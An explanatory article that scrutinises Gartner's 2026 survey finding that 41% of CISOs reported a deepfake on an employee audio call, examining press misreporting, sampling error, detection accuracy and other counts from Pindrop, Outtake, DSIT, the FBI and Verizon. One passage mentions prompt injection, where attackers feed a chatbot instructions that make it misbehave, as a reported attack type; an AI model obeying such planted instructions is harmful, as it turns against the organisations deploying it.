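# Gartner's 2026 survey on deepfake voice calls and how organisations can act on it

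## What Gartner asked and what it found

In September 2026 the research firm Gartner published a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs). In the previous 12 months, 41% of respondents reported at least one social engineering incident that involved a deepfake during an employee audio call, and 36% reported one during a video call. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to look or sound like a real person. Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than hacking software, to obtain money, information or access. In a typical deepfake call, the caller imitates an executive's voice and tells an employee to make a payment.

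Gartner surveyed 297 CISOs and people in equivalent roles between March and May 2026. The fullest public account is Gibson's (2026) *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*, on the South African news site IT-Online. Its wording is nearly identical to other outlets' coverage, so it probably reproduces Gartner's press release.

Respondents who answered in March 2026 were reporting on calls since March 2025, and nobody could report a call later than May 2026. The oldest incidents included in the figure were about 18 months old when the news reported it.

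### The terms

Phishing is the general term for messages whose sender poses as someone trustworthy to get a password, a payment or data from the recipient. Spear-phishing is phishing written for one particular person. In business email compromise (BEC), the request for money or data comes from a business email account that the fraudster has hijacked or imitated. Smishing is phishing by text message, and vishing is phishing by voice call.

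Someone who rings a help desk in their own voice and falsely claims to be an employee with a lost password is vishing without AI. With AI, the caller can use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that software generates from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. In a deepfake voice call, the caller uses a voice clone, or another AI-altered voice, to pass as someone else. In a June release, Gartner (2026) counts both pre-recorded and real-time fakes as deepfakes, so the term would cover a clip that a fraudster plays over the phone as well as a live conversation in a false voice.

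"Audio call" is also a broader term than "phone call", and would naturally include a voice-only meeting on Teams or Zoom. It is unclear whether respondents counted voicemails too.

### Who Gartner is

Gartner describes itself as a business and technology insights company. It trades on the New York Stock Exchange and has more than 2,500 experts. Its clients include both executives and technology providers, so it advises the people who buy security products and the companies that sell them. Its website offers the Magic Quadrant (a chart that ranks competing vendors in a market), private consultations with analysts, consulting projects, reviews of vendors' proposals, and conferences where companies can exhibit (Gartner, 2026).

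Gartner published the survey's figures on 22 September 2026, the first day of its three-day Security & Risk Management Summit in London. The figures come from a Gartner report called *AI-driven Social Engineering Attacks*, according to *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* (Poireault, 2026).

Gartner has a commercial interest in getting CISOs' attention, and presenting a striking number at a security conference helps it do that. It had also already taken a public position in June, when it listed deepfakes among four critical threats in which attackers have the advantage. None of this makes the 41% figure wrong. Craig Porter, the analyst who presented the survey, was fairly restrained, which suggests that Gartner wasn't only trying to frighten people about AI. He said that most attacks would continue to rely on users, stolen credentials, weak recovery processes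 and familiar technical methods.

The 41% figure for audio calls was circulating before September. Ucar, in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page last updated in June, traces it to a Gartner client report dated 28 May and calls the survey Gartner's "2026 CISO Role-Based Survey". The page is a secondary source, and Ucar has a product to promote, as he runs Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations. But his sample size of 297 and his 41% match the September coverage. He gives 35% for video calls, while that coverage gives 36%. One corrected answer could explain the difference, since 105 of 297 respondents rounds to 35% and 106 rounds to 36%. If Ucar has the name right, the deepfake questions were probably part of a longer questionnaire about the CISO's job.

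### The results side by side

Gartner also asked about older kinds of social engineering. The head counts below are Gartner's percentages multiplied by 297, the number of respondents, and assume that everyone answered every question.

| At least one incident in the previous 12 months | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Email phishing, spear-phishing or BEC | 79% | 235 |
| Vishing or smishing | 58% | 172 |
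| Deepfake during an employee audio call | 41% | 122 |
| Deepfake during a video call | 36% | 107 |

Nearly twice as many respondents reported an email incident as reported a deepfake on an audio call. The percentages count respondents who reported at least one incident, so a CISO who knew of one fake call all year counts the same as one who knew of fifty. The table therefore shows how widespread each kind of incident was among respondents, but not how often employees received deepfake calls or how much money anyone lost.

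It is unclear how the second and third rows relate. A deepfake voice call is a form of vishing, so anyone in the 41% ought to be in the 58% too. If respondents answered that way, about seven in ten of those who reported vishing or smishing also reported a deepfake on an audio call, which would be a remarkably high share for a technique that takes attackers extra effort. Respondents may instead have taken "vishing" to mean calls with an ordinary human voice and counted deepfakes separately. In that case the two groups could overlap a great deal or hardly at all, since together they make up less than 100% of respondents. Gartner would need to publish a cross-tabulation to settle this.

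### From the finding to the headlines

Most of the press coverage gives the percentages correctly somewhere in the text. The trouble is in the words around them.

*Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) appeared on the trade site ITPro. "Nearly half" is generous, since 122 of 297 respondents is about 27 short of a majority. "Hit" is the bigger problem, because most readers will take it to mean that the fraud worked or at least did some damage. The article itself describes the incidents as "attempts". Poireault also opened with "almost half", but accurately wrote that the CISOs had "reported" an incident.

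*Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026), published in Cyber Insurance News, says that four in ten CISOs had "sat through" a deepfake on an audio call. This wrongly implies that the CISOs were on the calls themselves, when Gartner had asked them about employees' calls. For a call to be counted in the 41%, someone generally had to suspect the voice, during the call or later, and the CISO had to be told. Many of the 122 CISOs in that group may never have heard the voice in question.

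Further down, Hinton is more careful than the headline writers. He says that detected attempts count alongside successful ones, and concludes that "41 percent describes exposure rather than loss". This conclusion is sensible because the published results don't separate frauds that worked from frauds that failed. But his premise is an interpretation, since Gartner's published wording uses "incident", which a respondent could have understood more narrowly.

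Kobie reported 41% for audio calls and "a further 36%" for video, which implies two separate groups of CISOs totalling 77%. Nothing in Gartner's results supports that, and a respondent who knew of both a fake audio call and a fake video call belongs in both figures. Kobie also used "a further" for the 58% who reported vishing or smishing, after giving 79% for email. Those two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have reported both. The mistake is easier to miss with audio and video because the total is under 100%.

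Between 41% and 77% of CISOs reported a deepfake on an audio or video call. The share is 41% if everyone with a video incident also had an audio one, and 77% if no one had both. The top of that range is very unlikely, given the results of Gartner's survey the year before. IT Pro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* reports that 44% of respondents to that survey had an audio incident, 36% had a video incident and 62% had a deepfake attack of any kind, so at least 18% had experienced both audio and video incidents.

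Some of the confusion starts with Gartner. The title of its September release, to which Hinton links, applies the 41% to deepfake incidents in general and doesn't mention audio calls. By November some coverage had stopped mentioning audio calls altogether. Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, gave 41% as the share of CISOs reporting any social engineering incident with a deepfake. That share is at least 41% and probably higher, because the figure omits CISOs who reported only a video incident.

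Poireault expanded "vishing" as video phishing, but the "v" stands for voice. The mistake would turn the 58% into a figure about video calls and text messages.

Gartner surveyed 297 security chiefs in spring 2026, and 41% knew of at least one incident in the past year in which they believed someone had used a deepfake on an employee's audio call.

### Missing from the public accounts

That sentence has to lean on "believed" because nobody who covered the survey explains how a respondent established that a voice was fake. A security team might have had a recording and run it through detection software. An employee might have found a caller's voice slightly odd, or the real executive might have said afterwards that she never rang. These are very different grades of evidence, and all of them could lead a CISO to answer yes. By Gibson's account, Gartner also concluded from the survey that AI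 is making the familiar signs of a fake less reliable. If so, some of the respondents' own identifications rest on signs that Gartner considers shaky, and other fake calls will have passed without anyone noticing. (The accounts attach no percentage to that conclusion either, so it is hard to tell whether it summarises the CISOs' answers or the analysts' opinion.)

The coverage does not define "incident". Practically every organisation of any size receives phishing emails, yet 21% of these CISOs reported no email incident in a whole year. Most likely, many of them counted only emails that needed a response, not those that a filter caught or an employee deleted. They may not have applied the same standard to deepfakes, because a cloned voice on the phone is still unusual enough that a security team might log a single failed attempt. The threshold may also have been low for all types of incident,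 since at its 2025 summit Gartner (2025) described that year's deepfake figure as "at least one minor incident".

"Employee audio call" is ambiguous. The employee could be the person who answers, with the fraudster posing as a chief executive or a supplier, or the person being impersonated, for instance to persuade a help desk to reset a password. Journalists split over the same point in 2025. IT Pro described calls with "a supposed employee", whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* described someone being impersonated on a call with an employee. The employee is more naturally read as the person who answers, and this reading also covers calls to the help desk, because help-desk staff are employees. But a respondent thinking only of executive fraud might have left out password-reset calls, and there is no way to check without the questionnaire.

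The accounts also do not explain how Gartner found its 297 respondents. It may have drawn them from its own clients, from conference delegates or from a commercial panel, and each would produce a different mix of organisations. The coverage does not mention countries, industries, company sizes or a response rate. Gartner (2025) did name the regions covered by the previous year's survey, which were North America, Asia/Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A CISO at a small manufacturer cannot tell from the coverage whether the 41% applies to firms like hers. Ucar repeatedly restates the figure as a share of "organizations", which makes it sound more general than a count of 297 security chiefs can be.

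## How much the 41% figure can support

### Sampling error

Even if Gartner had drawn its 297 respondents at random from all the world's CISOs, the 41% would still be an estimate with a margin around it, because a second random draw would have picked different people and produced a slightly different percentage. Statisticians usually express that margin as a 95% confidence interval. If the survey were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

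The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.41 and n = 297, it is 2.85 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 47%. "More than a third" is therefore as defensible as "nearly half", and a true share above 50% would be very unlikely.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. Nobody keeps a complete list of CISOs, so a research firm has to invite the ones it can reach, and many of them will ignore the invitation. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the result will be biased, and the interval doesn't include that error. Suppose that CISOs who had dealt with a deepfake voice call were twice as likely to take part as those who hadn't. A true share of 26% would then become 41% among the respondents.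 If they were half as likely to take part, perhaps because they didn't want to discuss it, the true share would be 58%. Both values are well outside the interval. Recruiting 1,200 respondents in the same way would shrink the margin to under 3 points but wouldn't reduce the bias.

Those ratios are invented, and they may be too harsh. If Ucar is right that the deepfake questions belonged to a general survey about the CISO's role, few people will have taken part or declined because of deepfakes. Recruiting from Gartner's clients could matter more. Organisations that pay for security research are probably larger than those that don't and have more staff looking for incidents.

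How likely an organisation is to report "at least one" incident depends heavily on its size. Suppose every employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of receiving a deepfake voice call that the CISO hears about. An organisation with 500 employees would have about a 5% chance of at least one such call. With 5,000 employees the chance would be 39%, and with 20,000 it would be 86%, although the threat to each employee is the same. The 41% is an average over the mix of sizes Gartner happened to recruit, so a CISO who told her board that the firm had a 41% chance of such a call next year could greatly overstate or understate the risk.

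### Comparison with 2025

Gartner asked similar questions a year earlier, in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, but the reported results differ. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), an interview with one of its analysts dated 2 September, gives 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls. IT Pro and TechRadar's *Watch out* both give 44% and 36%, and both quote Gartner's release of 22 September. The text of that release contains neither pair of numbers, so the journalists probably took theirs from the chart that came with it.

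Rounding could explain both the audio and video discrepancies without Gartner having changed its data. Gartner seems to have let respondents grade their incidents, since its analysts spoke of "minor" and "major" ones. As an invented example, suppose that 111 of the 302 leaders reported a minor audio incident and 20 reported a major one. Those shares are 36.8% and 6.6%, which a chart would show as 37% and 7%, and a journalist who added them up would get 44%. But the actual total is 43.4%, which rounds to 43%. If both video shares were rounded down, a total of 37% could similarly become 36%.

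On either version, the audio figure fell by 2 or 3 points between the surveys. The margin of error on that change is wider than on either survey because both results are uncertain. Each has a standard error of about 2.85 points, so the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points. A measured fall of 2 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6. If nothing had changed, two random samples of this size would still differ by 2 points or more about six times in ten. Gartner would have needed roughly 2,100 respondents in each year to bring the margin down to 3 points.

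The video figure barely changed and was lower than the audio figure in both years, which is some evidence that more CISOs encounter fake voices than fake video. The 2026 results alone are weaker evidence than they look. The gap was about 15 respondents, which would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if at least about 85 of the 107 CISOs who had a video incident also had an audio incident.

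The two surveys don't establish whether deepfake voice calls are rising or falling. Gibson nevertheless ran the 2026 result under the headline "Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise", and Page also used "on the rise", but neither gives an earlier Gartner figure for comparison. In 2025, Gartner likewise titled its own release "GenAI Attacks Are on the Rise" without publishing a figure for deepfakes from the year before. Deepfake voice calls may well be increasing, but other evidence is needed to show it.

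The flat result is evidence against a large increase spread at random across organisations. If the number of reported calls had doubled in that way, the share of organisations with at least one would have risen from 43% to about 68%, a change that would have shown up easily in surveys of this size. A doubling that fell mostly on organisations that were already targets might not have shown up, because their CISOs would have answered "yes" either way.

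All of this assumes that Gartner asked the same kind of people the same question in both years, and it may not have. Ucar calls the 2025 study the "AI Risk Management Survey" and warns that the two surveys differ in both population and question wording. The published descriptions of the audio question are similar, as both concern social engineering with a deepfake during a call with an employee. The respondents seem to differ more. In 2025 they were "cybersecurity leaders", which could include deputies and the heads of individual security teams, while in 2026 they were CISOs or the equivalent. The head of a security operations team may know about small incidents that never reach the CISO. A questionnaire about AI risk may also have attracted people with AI incidents to report, and it would have prompted respondents to think of AI when trying to remember an odd phone call. These differences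 would tend to raise the 2025 figure relative to the 2026 one, so there could have been a small real increase despite the apparent fall.

The best-known number from the 2025 survey is 62%, the share of organisations that had experienced any deepfake attack. It includes attacks on automated processes, where the deepfake has to fool software rather than an employee on a call, so the drop from 62% to 41% doesn't show that the problem shrank by a third in a year. According to IT Pro, 32% of respondents reported fake audio used against voice biometrics, which are systems that identify people by their voices. The figure for deepfakes used against face recognition or identity checks was 30%. An organisation that had one of these incidents but no fake calls would still be in the 62%. Subtracting the 43% or 44% that reported deepfake audio calls leaves 18% or 19% of respondents, about 55 people, who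 reported some kind of deepfake attack but none on an audio call.

The coverage of the 2026 survey gives no matching total, so the 41% can be compared only with the 43% or 44%. Ucar tells readers not to blend the two surveys, yet he opens his own page by dating the 62% to 2026 and adding "with 41% hit on audio calls", as if the 41% were part of the 62%.

### Severity

The 41% doesn't separate losses from failed attempts, so some of the incidents it includes may be successful defences. Hinton writes that most of the affected organisations have verification training and that it "did not stop the call". Training can't stop a call from arriving, but it can get an employee to check the request and report it, and that report would have put the employee's CISO in the 41%. Organisations whose staff don't report strange calls are more likely to be in the other 59%.

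The closest thing to a public measure of severity comes from the 2025 survey and concerns a different threat. Akif Khan, a Gartner analyst, told Infosecurity Magazine that approximately 5% of respondents had had a major incident involving an attack on AI applications, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a chatbot instructions that make it misbehave. Since 32% of respondents had experienced an attack of that type, about one in six of those attacked had a major incident. There is no good reason to expect the same ratio for deepfake voice calls, because one successful call can trigger a very large payment, while a failed one may waste only a few minutes of someone's time.

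Khan's 5% is a share of respondents, but it is easy to misquote as a share of incidents, which can be very different. Suppose that 41 of 100 organisations received a total of 200 deepfake voice calls, and that two of them each lost money to one call. Then 2% of all organisations lost money, about 5% of the affected organisations did, and 1% of the calls succeeded. A severity figure quoted without its denominator could be any of these three.

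It is also hard to assign a loss to the right kind of attack. TechRadar describes scammers who fake a chief executive's voice on a call, then switch to text-only deception, which is simpler and cheaper. If the victim pays after the last message, one security team might log the loss as a deepfake incident and another as smishing or business email compromise.

A CISO choosing defences would also want to know whether screening incoming calls reduces serious harm. Comparing organisations that screen calls with those that don't would not be enough to answer this, because the ones that buy screening software may also have stricter payment rules, which could explain any difference. Screening can also increase the number of incidents recorded. Suppose a firm without it notices ten deepfake voice calls in a year and loses money to one, so 10% of its recorded incidents do harm. If screening flags another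 40 calls that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and the firm still loses money to one, the share drops to 2% even though the software has prevented no losses. A convincing test would introduce screening in some randomly chosen offices and compare the money lost there with losses in the rest.

### Missed fakes and false alarms

Some of the CISOs' answers will be wrong, because the people on the calls missed a fake or thought they heard one when they hadn't. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their correction works here too. It needs two numbers:

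- Sensitivity is the share of organisations with a real deepfake incident on an audio call whose CISO reports one.
- Specificity is the share of organisations without such an incident whose CISO correctly reports none.

The "yes" answers come from both groups. Organisations with a real incident contribute the true rate multiplied by sensitivity. Organisations without one contribute the false alarms, which are (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Setting the sum equal to the reported rate and solving for the true rate gives:

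true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Gartner has not published the survey's sensitivity or specificity, so the values here are invented. Suppose sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.9, meaning that organisations miss many fakes but seldom raise a false alarm. The true rate is then 0.31 divided by 0.5, or 62%. Out of 1,000 organisations, 620 would have had an incident and 372 of those would have reported it. Another 38 of the remaining 380 would have reported one by mistake, making 410 reports, or 41%.

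If organisations catch most fakes but are quick to blame AI, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the same 41% would correspond to a true rate of 0.11 divided by 0.6, or 18%. About 183 of the 1,000 organisations would have had an incident, and 245 of the 410 "yes" answers would be mistakes.

The table gives the true rate behind a reported 41% for a wider range of values.

| | Specificity 1.0 | Specificity 0.9 | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.7 |
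|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 53% | 37% |
| Sensitivity 0.75 | 55% | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| Sensitivity 0.9 | 46% | 39% | 30% | 18% |

Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and the correction enlarges it because the 5.6-point margin must also be divided by the formula's denominator. The 62% becomes a range of about 51% to 73%, and the 18% becomes about 9% to 28%.

Fakes that nobody notices lower the reported figure. An employee who believes the caller won't report the call, and if the company discovers the loss weeks later, it may record it as ordinary invoice fraud. Other employees doubt a voice but tell only their manager. Human impostors raise the figure when staff mistake them for AI. People were impersonating executives over the phone long before voice clones existed, but an employee who learns today that the "finance director" was a fraudster may assume that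 software produced the voice, even if the caller was a person on a bad line. Employees may also find it less embarrassing to say that AI fooled them.

Even a professional security team could have a specificity as low as 0.7, because the question is about "at least one" incident and every call is another chance for a mistake. Suppose an organisation gets 20 calls a year from human impostors, and its staff mistake 2% of these callers for AI. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so the specificity is 0.67.

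Sensitivity also depends on the number of calls. If staff recognise 30% of fake voices, an organisation has a 30% chance of noticing a single deepfake voice call, but an 83% chance of noticing at least one if it receives five. A large organisation that gets many fraudulent calls could therefore easily answer "yes" whether or not any of the voices were synthetic.

Sensitivity and specificity can both change from year to year, which further weakens the comparison with 2025. Sensitivity will fall if fakes are getting harder to recognise, as Gartner believes. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.65 while specificity stayed at 0.9, reported rates of 43% and then 41% would correspond to true rates of 47% and then 56%. The survey would show a 2-point fall when the true rate had risen by 9 points. Publicity about deepfakes could instead push the reported rate up by making staff quicker to suspect AI. If sensitivity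 stayed at 0.8 and specificity dropped from 0.9 to 0.8, the same reported rates would mean the true rate had fallen from 47% to 35%.

Gartner could remove much of this uncertainty by counting only incidents with strong evidence that the voice was synthetic, such as a recording that a specialist has examined. A denial from the real executive would not be enough, because the caller could still have been a human impostor. Specificity would then be close to 1, and the resulting figure would be a minimum for the organisations surveyed. It would probably be well below 41%, since few companies record every call.

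## How the figure compares with other counts

Several other organisations have tried to count deepfakes or impersonation at work, and their results are far apart. In surveys from 2026, the share of respondents who reported something of the kind runs from about a quarter to 84%. The FBI, meanwhile, received only 135 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 that mentioned AI. Much of the spread comes from method, and four questions help to explain it:

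- Who answered? The head of security at a large bank will hear of more attacks than the owner of a small shop.
- What counted as a case? It could be a suspicion, a failed attempt, a loss or a confirmed theft of data.
- What period did the count cover? "Ever" gives a higher figure than "in the past 12 months".
- Who paid for it? A company that sells a defence gains from a high figure, and it also writes the questions.

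### Surveys of security leaders

Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection for voice and video, published its 2026 Deepfake Readiness Index on 28 September, six days after Gartner's release. According to its press release, reproduced in IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), 74% of 250 US security leaders at enterprises with at least 1,000 employees "have encountered or suspect a deepfake attack in the past year". Palmer's *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (2026) gives the sample as "over 250".

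Pindrop's figure is 33 points above Gartner's 41%, and with samples of this size, chance accounts for only about 8 points either way. The word "suspect" probably explains some of the gap. Gartner's respondents may have reported suspicions too, but Pindrop explicitly asked for them. Asking for suspicions should bring in more real attacks and more false alarms, both of which raise the reported rate.

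Pindrop also counted more kinds of attack. Gartner's 41% covers only employees' audio calls, whereas *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists help-desk calls, remote job interviews and video meetings among the openings for attackers. It is fairer to compare Pindrop's figure with the 62% of Gartner's 2025 respondents who reported a deepfake attack of any kind. Those two figures differ by 12 points, which differences in wording and company size could easily produce.

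The effect of the US sample is harder to judge. Fraudsters may favour American companies, whose executives often speak at length on public earnings calls, but Pindrop surveyed no other country for comparison. The 1,000-employee minimum probably matters more, because a larger workforce receives more calls.

Pindrop has a commercial interest here, since only 10% of its respondents had tools built specifically for deepfakes and the other 90% are potential customers. The press release also cites Pindrop's own data, in which "AI-driven attacks" rose by 1,680% between the last quarter of 2024 and June 2026. Without the starting number, that could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 178 or from 10,000 to 178,000. If such growth were spread widely across organisations, it would be hard to reconcile with Gartner's figure for audio calls, which barely changed between 2025 and 2026. Pindrop's customers include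 14 of the top 20 banks, so its data may largely describe calls to banks' contact centres, where criminals try to get into customers' accounts.

Another widely quoted figure, 53%, covers impersonation in general, not only deepfakes. *Employee Impersonations Hit 53% of Companies Last Year* (Rowe, 2026) takes it from the *2026 State of Digital Risk Report*, which the security firm Outtake produced with Cybersecurity Insiders, a community of security professionals. They surveyed 1,138 people responsible for security and fraud in early 2026, and 53% said someone had impersonated an executive or employee of their organisation in the past year, which was mostly 2025. Outtake's press release, *84% of Organizations Hit by Digital Risk Incidents Last Year* (2026), gives the same percentage but a sample of "900+". The discrepancy is careless, but it hardly changes the margin of error, which is about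 3 points either way.

An attack did not have to involve AI to count towards the 53%. Rowe notes that an old-fashioned phishing email could count, and *AI Threats Are Outpacing Enterprise Cybersecurity Defenses in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes the impersonation as happening "online". A fake social media profile in a chief executive's name would therefore qualify, while an ordinary phone call might not. KnowBe4's *Majority of Organizations Hit by Targeted Impersonation Attacks* (2026) quotes Outtake's data on alerts about impersonated executives, which fits this reading. About 54% of the alerts came from social platforms and 35% from video platforms. Phone calls are not among the listed sources, but software that monitors public websites couldn't detect them.

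According to Cybersecurity Dive, Outtake also found that 47% of companies had "already encountered" AI-generated media that impersonated an executive or brand representative, or suspected that they had. This includes both deepfake videos and voice clones. Some companies could be in the 47% but not the 53%, because "already" sets no time limit and a brand representative need not be an employee. The two figures therefore don't establish Rowe's conclusion that many of the impersonations in the 53% used AI. Outtake sells protection against this kind of impersonation.

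Two smaller surveys show how much the result can depend on who is asked and what the question is. Modulate's *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026* reports that 84% of more than 150 finance and online retail leaders faced "sophisticated voice attacks" in the last year, a phrase that could include skilled human callers. Tandem polled 85 people from financial institutions during a webinar on deepfakes, and about one in four reported a suspected or confirmed incident. Those attendees weren't necessarily heads of security, and many may not have known what their colleagues had dealt with, though people who attend such a webinar might be expected to report more incidents than average.

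### A random sample of businesses

None of these surveys appears to have used a random sample of organisations. The UK government uses one in its annual survey, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office fund and the research company Ipsos conducts. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses by size, sector and region. The results include failed attacks.

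In the previous 12 months, 12% of businesses had found someone impersonating the organisation or its staff "in emails or online". Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share was 47%. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the margin of error on that figure is about 8 points, but this is much smaller than the 35-point gap between the two rates. A survey of only large companies would have reported almost four times the national rate, even if every respondent answered accurately.

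Gartner's respondents look much more like large UK businesses than typical ones. Of those respondents, 79% reported an email phishing, spear-phishing or BEC incident, while DSIT found phishing at 38% of all UK businesses and 63% of large ones, though the questions are not identical. Gartner's respondents may come from organisations that are bigger than the average large UK business or better at noticing attacks. Their 41% figure for deepfake audio calls is therefore probably too high for businesses in general.

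The UK survey can't provide a better figure for deepfake voice calls, because its list of attacks has no category for phone calls or for AI. Respondents might have counted a cloned voice on a Teams call as online impersonation. A fake voice on an ordinary phone line would fit best under "other", which 2% of businesses and 7% of large ones chose, but some respondents probably wouldn't have considered it a cyber attack. The share of businesses reporting online impersonation of any kind fell from 17% in 2023/2024 to 12%. The survey is well conducted and the decline is real, but deepfake voice calls could have increased over the same period without affecting that figure.

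Ipsos also interviewed 44 of the organisations in depth. Most weren't explicitly aware of attackers using AI against them but assumed it was happening, for instance to write phishing emails. Some of the deepfakes reported in the surveys of security leaders may also have been assumed rather than confirmed.

### Complaints and confirmed breaches

Crime reports and investigations don't depend on a security chief's memory of the past year, but they have other gaps, including incidents that nobody reports.

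The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from individuals and businesses. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of them (2.2%) as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The comparison tables for older victims show no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier count to calculate a trend from.

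"AI Related" means only that the complaint mentions AI, so it could cover someone who lost money in a fake fund that promised to trade with AI. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The label also misses victims who never realised that a criminal had used AI, which the FBI believes is common in investment fraud.

Business email compromise (BEC) is the most relevant category for a company worried about callers impersonating its chief executive. Despite the name, the FBI's definition also covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. The FBI received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of them, about one in 183, mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or 1% of the BEC total. Some of the 135 will concern AI-written emails, since the FBI lists both those and voice cloning as uses of AI in BEC.

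Each complaint has only one crime type, so the breakdown by crime type should add up to the AI total, but it falls short by 8,868 complaints and about $95 million. Even if all the missing money came from BEC, complaints that mention AI would account for only about 4% of all BEC losses. Victims may well have overlooked AI in many other cases, but their complaints are not evidence that deepfakes account for most BEC fraud.

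The FBI does not count vishing separately. Its phishing category, with 191,561 complaints, combines emails, text messages and phone calls. Its closest figure for voice clones is the $5 million that victims lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Those victims are families rather than companies, and the figure may include losses to callers who used no AI.

Confirmed breaches show more clearly how attackers get into company networks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses more than 22,000 of them in 145 countries, from October 2024 to November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including incident-response firms, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurance brokers. Social engineering was the main pattern in 16% of breaches. Phishing featured in 16%, and pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an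 invented story, featured in 6%.

Six per cent of 22,000 is about 1,300 breaches. Verizon notes that pretexting frequently happens by voice, though also by email and text, and has become a more common way into networks for ransomware and extortion gangs. NINJIO's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts phones at around a quarter of all social engineering vectors in Verizon's data. If that share applied to the 16% of breaches involving social engineering, attackers would have used phones in about 4% of all breaches, though this may include text messages. This is good evidence that phone-based deception gets attackers into real networks. It doesn't show how often the voice was synthetic, because pretexting includes calls with or without a cloned voice.

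IBM's annual breach study found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That total combines deepfake impersonation with AI-enabled malware, so it doesn't show what share of breaches involved fake voices.

### What an incident costs

Pindrop reports that, among organisations that had experienced or suspected a deepfake attack, nearly half put the costs at $500,000 or more and about a quarter at $1 million or more. These costs include direct losses, remediation and staff time. Another result is that 49% reported follow-on attacks such as ransomware. Palmer instead applies the 49% to the $500,000 figure and calls both amounts "losses", which suggests that the money went to the criminals.

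About 185 of Pindrop's 250 respondents were affected, and a quarter of those, or about 46 organisations, had costs of $1 million or more each. Together, their costs would be at least $46 million, which is more than the $30.3 million the FBI recorded for AI-related BEC in all of 2025.

The two amounts don't flatly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the FBI's BEC figure leaves out deepfakes used for other crimes, such as stealing data. If a fake help-desk call led to ransomware, a respondent may have counted the whole clean-up as part of the deepfake's cost. Companies also don't report many incidents. In the UK, only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. But applying that rate to the FBI's figure would raise it only to about $76 million, for a country with thousands of large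 companies.

Other surveys suggest much lower costs. In Modulate's survey, 53% put the cost of a single incident at "$5K–$25K+", although the plus sign leaves the top of the range open. DSIT asked businesses what their most disruptive breach or attack of any type had cost, and the median answer was £0. Among medium and large businesses, the median was £30 and the 95th percentile was £10,000. Most of those attacks were phishing emails, and a successful deepfake voice call could cost far more. Even so, Pindrop's results imply that about 18% of large US enterprises incurred costs of $1 million or more from a single deepfake incident, and that is hard to believe without much more evidence. The results are better evidence that some companies suffered serious harm than of what a fake call typically costs.

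In the FBI's data, the average loss was about $224,000 for BEC complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $123,000 for all BEC complaints. This could mean that criminals save AI for bigger targets or that AI helps them get more money. Because only 135 complaints mentioned AI, a few very large losses could also explain the difference.

### Different units

The table sets the main counts beside Gartner's.

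| Source | Sample | Unit counted | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2026 | 297 CISOs or equivalent | Respondents reporting at least one incident | 41% had a deepfake on an employee audio call | Depends on staff recognising a fake and telling the CISO |
| Pindrop, 2026 | 250 US security leaders at large enterprises | Respondents who encountered or suspect an attack | 74%, all channels | Invites suspicions; sponsor sells deepfake detection |
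| Outtake | 1,138 security, fraud and risk leaders | Organisations with an executive or employee impersonated | 53%, with or without AI | Broad definition; sponsor sells protection against impersonation |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random | Businesses that identified an attack | 12% impersonated in emails or online; 47% of large businesses | No category for phone calls or AI |
| FBI | 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 | Complaints | 22,364 mention AI, including 135 about BEC | Victims must report the crime and mention AI |
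| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches from almost 100 contributors | Confirmed breaches | 16% social engineering; 6% involved pretexting | Omits failed calls and cases that contributors never saw |

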